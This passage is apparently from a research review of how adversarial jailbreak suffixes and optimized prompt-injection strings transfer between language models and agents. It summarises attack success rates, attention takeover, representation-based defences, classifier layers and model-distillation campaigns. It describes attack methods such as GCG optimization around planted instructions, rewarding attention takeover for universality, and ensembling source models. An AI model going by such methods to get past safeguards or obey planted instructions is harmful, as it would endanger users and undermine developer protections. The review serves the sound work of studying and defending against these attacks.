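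GCG suffixes had about 1.5 times as much influence as other added text, including handwritten instructions to cooperate. In some layers, the suffixes accounted for nearly all of the attention output, with almost none coming from the request. The model can still answer the request, presumably because the reply's tokens can attend to it directly.

The suffixes varied widely in how many instructions they worked on, with the strongest working on 20% to 60%. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that the more universal suffixes also took over more of the attention, with a correlation of 0.55 at the layer where the link was strongest. The pattern held even among attempts that the model refused, so it is not just a by-product of success. A suffix that crowds out the request before it depends little on what that request is, which would explain why it works on many.

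When the search also rewarded takeover, the average suffix worked on 21% of instructions on Gemma, up from 11%, and on 9% on Llama 3.1, up from 2%. To defend against the attacks, the researchers reduced takeover by weakening the strongest 1% of the attention links from the user's message to the template tokens. On sets of attacks that had succeeded 60% of the time, the success rate fell to 9% on Gemma, 16% on Qwen 2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1, while scores on ordinary tasks fell by about two points at most.

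"Universal" here means that a suffix works for many requests on one model. Ben-Tov and colleagues optimized separate suffixes for each of their three models and did not test whether strong takeover on one model predicts success on another. It plausibly could, since every chatbot has some tokens between the user's message and its reply, but the templates and the attention heads that process them differ between models.

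### Attacks on text and attacks on activations

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, by Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, makes an argument about networks that have the same outputs but different representations. The argument also applies to refusal directions. In the example below, model B stores the same two numbers as model A in the opposite order, so its refusal component is the second number.

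| | Model A | Refusal in A | Model B | Refusal in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | (4, 1) | 4 | (1, 4) | 4 |
| Request with suffix | (1, 3) | 1 | (3, 1) | 1 |
| Request, with (−3, 2) added to the activations | (1, 3) | 1 | (−2, 6) | 6 |

The suffix works equally well on both models because each one converts the text into its own representation. Adding the vector (−3, 2) directly to model A's activations has the same effect as the suffix, but adding it to model B's activations strengthens the refusal.

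In general, let the first network compute $\mathbf{w} \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its representation of input $x$. The second has the representation $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the readout $Q^{\top}\mathbf{w}$, for some invertible matrix $Q$. The two matrices cancel, so the outputs are equal for every input, with or without a suffix. But if an attacker adds $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ to the activations, the first network's output changes by $\mathbf{w} \cdot \boldsymbol{\delta}$ and the second's by

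$$\mathbf{w} \cdot (Q\boldsymbol{\delta})$$

If $Q$ is a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the best attack on the first network has, on average, no effect on the second. The effect typically deviates from zero, in either direction, by $1/\sqrt{H}$ of its original size, which is less than 2% for 4,096 dimensions.

To attack language models' activations, Gupta and colleagues used soft prompts, which are embeddings that correspond to no text. These failed on independently developed models, even when the models' embeddings had the same length, but transferred consistently among 13 versions of one Llama 3 model fine-tuned on three different datasets. Fine-tuning had changed the directions of the activations little, so their average cosine similarity was above 0.9 between versions, compared with less than 0.05 between independent models.

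Text attacks transferred better between different models, but not reliably. The researchers optimized suffixes on pairs of models that accept both images and text, then tested them on 14 other models without including an image. A single suffix could succeed on anywhere from 0% to 100% of requests depending on the target, and success seemed higher on targets built on the same language model as the sources. Real models can respond differently to unusual text. The mathematical example avoids this difficulty by giving both networks identical outputs.

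### A defence that makes representations less similar

If transfer depends on shared representations, making a model's representations less like those of other models should protect it. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five open chatbots by adding a small set of trainable weights to each and training the chatbot to represent 30 harmful requests differently from a fixed second model, the anchor. The training used no suffixes, and its objective also preserved ordinary behaviour and pulled the representations of harmful requests toward refusal.

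The researchers tested the defence with 2,000 GCG prompts from 20 source models. On Mistral-7B, the success rate fell from 36% to about 1%. The other four models started at only about 2% to 5% and ended at between 0% and 1.1%, so only the Mistral result is informative.

The defence worked, but probably not for the reason given. When Wertheizer and colleagues removed the part of the objective that pushes Mistral away from its anchor, the transferred attacks still failed completely, so the rest of the training was enough to stop the suffixes. But Mistral's refusal rate on harmless requests rose by 32 percentage points, compared with 4 in the full version, so the push away from the anchor made the defence more precise. The defence also worked when the anchor was an undefended copy of the model itself, so the model does not need to move away from a likely source of attacks.

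The defence also does not remove the weakness to suffixes in general. GCG run directly on the defended models still succeeded on 40% of requests with Mistral and 54% with Vicuna, down from 76% and 86%.

Wertheizer and colleagues also measured representation similarity and suffix transfer between open models. Within families of related models, the correlation between the two was 0.91, or 0.78 if one excluded model is included. Between families, it was −0.34, so more similar models tended to share slightly fewer attacks. The correlation within families may be due in large part to how easy the target models are to jailbreak. Of the 26 pairs used to calculate it, 15 are from the Mistral family, whose members have almost identical representations and are mostly easy to jailbreak. Another 10 are from the Llama family, whose members are somewhat less similar and harder to jailbreak.

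The raw success rates show how much depends on the target:

| Target | Suffixes from the target itself | Suffixes from other models |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralChat | 81% | 60–82% |
| Mistral-7B | 69% | 19–38% |
| Vicuna-7B | 17% | 8–25% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23% | 0–1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1% | 0–1% |

Almost every suffix worked on NeuralChat and almost none worked on Llama 3, whichever model the suffix came from. These success rates include requests that a model would have answered without a suffix, and there may be many of those for NeuralChat. Vicuna and Llama 2 had very similar representations, scoring 0.93 out of 1 on one measure, yet Vicuna's suffixes worked on Llama 2 only 1% of the time.

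Suffixes transfer unusually well between some pairs of models. Suffixes from Starling succeeded on 73% of requests to OpenChat, the model Starling was built from, and suffixes from OpenChat succeeded on 78% of requests to Starling. Suffixes from any other source succeeded on at most 58% of requests to either model. Meade and colleagues had found a similar link between the two, probably because Starling inherited OpenChat's weights.

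### Do poorly optimized suffixes generalize better?

Zou and colleagues saw overfitting late in their 2023 search, which suggests that lowering a suffix's loss on the source model can make it less useful on other models. Wertheizer and colleagues report a similar pattern between requests. They tested 15 suffixes from five source models on Mistral, using 29 requests that the suffixes had not been optimized for. Suffixes with a high loss, which GCG had optimized poorly, succeeded 71.3% of the time, compared with 46.3% for those with a low loss. They suggest that a long search fits a suffix too closely to its original request.

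A second experiment of theirs suggests the opposite, that further optimization helps a little. They stopped GCG on Mistral after different numbers of steps and tried the suffixes on other requests. The success rate was 30.0% after 10 steps and 36.2% after 500. This comparison is more informative because the source model and original requests stayed the same, whereas both varied across the 15 suffixes. Some of the surprisingly high success after only 10 steps may come from requests that Mistral would have answered anyway.

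The finding also seems specific to Mistral. On Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-7B, suffixes worked on less than 1% of the requests they weren't optimized for. Wertheizer and colleagues conclude that this kind of universality results from insufficient safety training and is not a basic property of language models.

### What this means for the distillation hypothesis

The work on refusal and attention describes what happens inside a target model when a suffix succeeds, while the distillation hypothesis proposes why a suffix found on one model works on a particular other model. The two are compatible, and the work on refusal and attention suggests how distillation could make suffixes transfer.

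Training a student model on its teacher's answers makes it respond to text more like the teacher, so a suffix that weakens refusal in one may be more likely to weaken it in the other. Angell and colleagues did not train their students on any of their teachers' refusals, so any such effect in their experiments must have come from a broader change in how the students process text.

The accounts differ on how much of the transfer depends on the student having learned from the target. If a suffix that strongly suppresses refusal in one chatbot usually does so in others, Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's answers may have added little, and GPT-3.5 may just have been easy to push away from refusal. The distillation hypothesis predicts more specifically that suffixes from a student should lower the refusal component more in its own teacher than in an equally weak model that didn't teach it. Researchers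 could test this on open models by measuring the suffix push in both targets before and after distillation. Only OpenAI could do this for GPT-3.5, because it requires access to the model's activations.

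## Transfer to the commercial systems of 2025 and 2026

Attack strings optimized on a small open model now rarely work on leading closed models, though GPT-3.5 remains easy to attack. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tested strings optimized on Alibaba's Qwen3-4B against GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and fewer than 2% of the attempts succeeded.

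The comparison with 2023 is inexact because Hofer and colleagues tested whether AI agents obey planted instructions, not whether chatbots answer harmful requests. Recent studies of chatbot jailbreaks mostly cover older models.

### Planted instructions in AI agents

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as email or online banking. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in something the agent will read. For example, a user might ask the agent who else is coming to an event, and the calendar entry might contain an instruction to email a stranger. The attack succeeds if the agent sends the email.

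Hofer and colleagues ran their tests in AgentDojo, which simulates an office, a bank, a travel service and the messaging program Slack. They wrote the attacker's instruction in plain English and used GCG to optimize 15 tokens before it and 15 after it. They chose the tokens to make the model begin its reply with a promise to carry out the instruction, such as "I will delete the file". In a universal version, the same 30 tokens had to work with different instructions and different user tasks. Software then checked whether the agent had carried out the instruction, for example by sending an email or moving money, so the results do not depend on a judge's reading of an answer.

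A model might not refuse the planted action itself, since it would send the same email if its user asked. The attack has to make the model follow instructions in a document, which is a different problem from overcoming a refusal. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about jailbreaks, although the search algorithm is the same.

The researchers tested transfer on 20 combinations of user task and planted instruction, using only strings that had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B. They ran each string six times on each new model. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

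| Target | Strings for one task | Universal strings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

Model size alone does not explain the failures. Qwen3-235B has almost 60 times as many parameters as the source model and still complied about a quarter of the time. The success rate drops sharply when the target comes from a different developer than the source, as one would expect if transfer depends on shared data, methods or outputs. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these three factors.

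Some of the success within the Qwen family may come from the instruction itself rather than the optimized tokens. On Qwen3-4B, the instruction alone worked about 25% of the time in the Slack tasks and 20% in the banking tasks, though almost never in the other two settings. Hofer and colleagues do not report this baseline for the larger Qwen models.

GPT-5 also resists attacks made specifically for it. The researchers used GPT-5 to write readable injections and revise them according to how well they worked on the target. The injections succeeded in 4.7% of runs against GPT-5 and 45.2% against Qwen3-4B. GPT-5 often asked for more details instead of acting. A model this resistant would show little transfer from any source model, related or not. Across four separate searches, though, at least one injection worked for 30% of the task combinations.

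The test probably understates what an attacker could achieve, because all the strings came from a single model. Meade and colleagues found that suffixes optimized on two Vicuna models at once transferred to GPT-3.5 far better than suffixes optimized on either one alone. The universal strings in the table show a similar effect on a smaller scale. They worked less often than the others on Qwen3-4B itself but more often on each of the larger Qwen models and on Gemini. Hofer and colleagues accept that optimizing on several models could raise transfer between families.

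Further evidence suggests that the barrier also applies to attacks other than GCG. Hofer and colleagues cite a public competition, described by Dziemian and colleagues, in which 95 attacks that succeeded on Qwen failed on every closed model.

### Jailbreak suffixes on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini

Two papers that introduce new suffix attacks also report jailbreak rates on closed models. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) optimized one universal suffix on Vicuna-7B with each method and tried it on every request. *SALSA* (Rajput and Subramanyam, 2026) allowed 100 suffixes per request and counted a success if any worked. It compared its attack with an earlier one, AmpleGCG-Plus, under the same rule.

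| Attack | Source models | Suffixes per request | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Vicuna-7B | 1 | 30% | 0% | – | 4% | 0% |
| TAO-Attack | Vicuna-7B | 1 | 82% | 8% | – | 6% | 4% |
| AmpleGCG-Plus | Llama-2-13B-Chat | 100 | 98% | – | 1% | – | – |
| AmpleGCG-Plus | also Vicuna and Guanaco | 100 | – | – | 22% | – | – |
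| SALSA | Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 | 100 | 99% | – | 45% | – | – |

Plain GCG's 30% success rate on GPT-3.5 is close to the 34.3% that Zou and colleagues measured in 2023 with a suffix optimized only on Vicuna. The model version, requests and judge differed, so the close match is partly luck, but GPT-3.5 clearly did not become immune. A stronger attack nearly tripled the rate on GPT-3.5 but made little difference on GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini.

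The small rates in the upper two rows are hard to distinguish from zero. All of them are multiples of 2%, which suggests that Xu and colleagues used about 50 requests, so 4% would be two answers. They optimized the suffix on 25 of these requests, and they don't report how often the models answer the requests without it.

SALSA's much higher figure of 45% on GPT-4o counts success within 100 tries per request. If every suffix had the same independent chance of working on every request, a 0.6% chance would produce that figure. Some requests were probably much easier than others, in which case the average rate per suffix would be higher than 0.6%. Extra tries made a large difference in Rajput and Subramanyam's tests on Llama-2-13B-Chat, where one suffix worked on 5% of requests, 15 on 48%, and 100 on 96%.

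Allowing more attempts also produces more accidental successes. A model that answered a harmful request once in every hundred attempts with no attack would comply with 63% of requests within 100 attempts. The weaker version of AmpleGCG-Plus provides an informal check for GPT-4o. Its 100 suffixes succeeded on only 1% of requests, so accidents cannot account for SALSA's 45%. There is no comparable check for GPT-3.5, and the 99% there may include many answers that a random string would also have produced.

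These results are good evidence that a source model does not have to imitate its target. SALSA's suffixes came from Google, Alibaba and Meta models that were not built as copies of ChatGPT, and they beat a competing attack that drew on Vicuna. AmpleGCG-Plus reached a 98% attack success rate on GPT-3.5 with suffixes from Llama-2-13B-Chat alone.

These results do not show that imitation has no effect. GPT-3.5's success rates are too close to 100% for any extra benefit from an imitation model to appear. On GPT-4o, adding Vicuna and Guanaco as sources raised AmpleGCG-Plus's success rate from 1% to 22%, which could be due to Vicuna's training on ChatGPT or to having more sources. Rajput and Subramanyam favour the variety of sources as the explanation for their attack's success, but about three quarters of the suffixes it used came from one of the three source models. A comparison of sources would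 have to keep the attack method the same.

*SALSA* and *TAO-Attack* did not test GPT-5 or Claude. *SlotGCG* (2026) reports effective transfer from Vicuna-7B to several closed models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. This result is the main recent evidence against a general decline in transfer.

### One set of prompts for many models

All these rates are hard to compare because the suffixes, requests and judges differ. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), a public set of safety tests run by Stanford researchers, avoided most of this problem for a short time. It gave nine models the harmful requests from HarmBench, first directly and then with prompts from HarmBench's GCG transfer attack. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B rated the answers, and their average rating runs from 0 for harmful to 1 for harmless. A large drop in this average between the direct requests and the attack prompts means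 that the attack worked well.

| Model | Direct requests | GCG transfer prompts | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024) | 0.633 | 0.281 | 0.352 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 0.898 | 0.602 | 0.296 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 0.829 | 0.622 | 0.207 |
| GPT-4o mini (July 2024) | 0.849 | 0.765 | 0.084 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | 0.913 | 0.625 | 0.288 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 0.981 | 0.879 | 0.102 |
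| Llama 3 8B | 0.727 | 0.630 | 0.097 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.640 | 0.483 | 0.157 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.451 | 0.314 | 0.137 |

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, each later model in the table lost less than the company's previous one. This is the clearest sign in any single test that resistance to transferred suffixes improved during 2024. But the models also differ in size and price, so their release dates may not explain the results. HarmBench was already public by then, so developers could have trained their models on similar prompts without making them much safer against new suffixes.

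The distillation hypothesis does not easily explain the drop for Claude 3 Haiku, which was about as large as GPT-4 Turbo's and larger than GPT-4o's, although none of the source models had learned from Claude. The main argument for the hypothesis in 2023 was the contrast between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which nearly disappears here. GPT-3.5 still had the largest drop, as the hypothesis predicts, but it also had the weakest defences against direct requests among the six OpenAI and Anthropic models.

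The choice of judges depended partly on which models would grade harmful answers. When Kaiyom and colleagues tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet on one set of particularly harmful answers, it graded only 73% of them, mostly because it refused the others, while GPT-4o graded them all.

HELM Safety lacks the data to extend this comparison to the models of 2025. An early release from Stanford NLP (2024) includes a result file, dated October 2024, for the GCG transfer prompts, but a May 2025 release from Stanford NLP (2025) does not. A later release uses the HarmBench requests without the attacks that Mazeika and colleagues had added to them.

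The newer scores on direct requests are still useful as baselines. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists 0.98 for GPT-5, 0.92 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.65 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.40 for Grok 4. Almost any success on GPT-5 would be due to the attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, evidently gives many harmful answers without a suffix, so a high attack success rate on that model means little unless the researchers subtract the harmful answers it gives to direct requests.

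### Defences in commercial systems

A suffix sent to a commercial chatbot may have to get past input and output classifiers as well as the model's own safety training. The model may also reason about the request before it replies, and the vendor can look for suspicious patterns across an account's requests.

Each layer of defense lowers an attack's overall success rate. For example, a suffix might pass the input classifier half the time, jailbreak the model 30% of the time and produce an answer that passes the output classifier 10% of the time. If these chances are independent, the whole attack works 1.5% of the time. Someone who saw only the final rate might conclude that the model had become resistant to suffixes, although it would still be about as vulnerable as GPT-3.5 was to the Vicuna-only suffix.

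Output classifiers should be especially effective against transferred suffixes, because gibberish in a prompt cannot confuse a classifier that reads only the answer. The attacker would have to make the model disguise its answer, but Hayase and colleagues found that transferred suffixes give practically no control over the answer's exact wording.

None of the 2026 transfer studies measured how much classifiers contribute to low success rates, because outside researchers normally cannot switch them off. Filters stopped old suffixes in the earlier tests on open models and GPT-3.5. They are also a plausible cause of the low jailbreak rates on the systems of 2025 and 2026, but a less plausible cause of the agent results. Many of the instructions planted in the agent tests looked ordinary, such as sending a short greeting to an email address, so a classifier for dangerous content would be unlikely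 to block them. However, a vendor could have a separate filter for injected instructions.

The effect of reasoning is easier to isolate, because Qwen3-235B comes in a version trained to reason at length before it answers. In the tests by Hofer and colleagues, this version obeyed 21.7% of the single-task strings and 22.3% of the universal ones, compared with 24.4% and 29.6% for the ordinary version. Those differences are small for a test with 20 task combinations, and chance could explain much of them. Reasoning of this kind does not account for a fall from about 25% to under 2%. GPT-5 may have learned to use its reasoning to check for attacks, which would have a larger effect, but this comparison cannot test that.

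Even if old suffixes rarely work, an attacker who adapts to the defence may still succeed. Hofer and colleagues cite work by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past 12 published defences, with success rates above 90%. Gradient-based attacks were the least effective in that work. When Hofer and colleagues replaced GCG's gradient-based shortlist with random tokens in experiments with Qwen3-4B, the attack did at least as well, with about 33% success compared with 25%. The attacker still needed the open model to score the candidates, so having its weights remained an advantage.

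*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how Anthropic monitors accounts for attempts to copy Claude. Classifiers look for signs of copying, such as prompts that ask Claude to write out its reasoning for use as training data, and other tools look for coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts. A prompt that may be harmless on its own is not normal use when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations on it. Anthropic says it also shares technical indicators with other companies, has tightened checks on new accounts, and is developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training a copy.

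Monitoring could do little about a suffix found entirely on an open model, because the attacker may need to send the vendor only one prompt. It is more likely to catch an attack that tries 100 suffixes for each request. It could also stop an attacker from building an imitation model. However, Angell and colleagues needed only 52,000 harmless answers, about a third of the smallest campaign that Anthropic reports detecting, to make a student model's attacks transfer better. It is unknown whether Anthropic would notice a campaign of that size with varied questions. Its statement gives no figures for the effect of monitoring on jailbreaks.

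### Large-scale copying of closed models

The attackers of 2023 could use Vicuna, a ready-made imitation of ChatGPT trained on about 70,000 conversations. Vendors now say competitors are copying their models on a much larger scale. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 150,000 of these to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax.

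In June, Anthropic said that operators linked to Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had carried out the largest distillation campaign yet, according to a Reuters report summarized in Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). In an advisory of 8 September, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling models. Anthropic's own list had by then grown to seven laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). At the end of September, OpenAI alleged that Moonshot had distilled its models too, according to Ruberry's Semafor report, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

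Critics dispute both the evidence for the distillation accusations and the motive behind them. Chen and Zhang's article in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, quotes Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a widely used technique and said the accusations were meant to hold back China's progress. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the article was published. In July, after US claims that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the product of "IP theft", several researchers pointed to a lack of evidence for distillation, and some credited the model's technical innovations instead (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

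In its February statement, Anthropic says it traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of release. But the statement does not include the underlying records, and Anthropic uses the findings to argue for US export controls, which it already supported. Even if every detail is right, the number of exchanges collected does not show how much of a finished model's behaviour came from Claude. EconoTimes similarly points out that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured how much the Chinese AI industry as a whole depends on distillation.

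The conditions of 2023 have only partly returned. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have released models with open weights, so an attacker could compute gradients on a possible imitation of Claude. But Vicuna was fine-tuned entirely on shared ChatGPT conversations, which probably included many refusals. The reported campaigns to collect Claude's answers targeted coding, tool use and reasoning, and those answers would be one of many sources of training data for a large model. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which could pass on Claude's preferences without its wording.

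Copying a model without its refusals might still help an attacker, as it did in Angell and colleagues' experiments. Anthropic warns that illicit copies are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards. A copy that never refuses would be useless for finding suffixes until someone trained it to refuse, which an attacker with the weights could do. The size of the newer models is a more practical obstacle, since GCG needed 72 gigabytes of GPU memory for the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna and the leading Chinese models are many times larger.

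The test of the distillation hypothesis is whether suffixes from one of these models work better on its alleged teacher than on other closed models of similar strength. Anthropic's statement includes no such test, and the 2026 transfer studies used none of the three companies' models as sources. The nearest case is Qwen3-4B, whose strings failed on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic later accused the Qwen laboratory of copying Claude, but Qwen3-4B came out in 2025, and nothing in the reported accusation connects that model with Claude.
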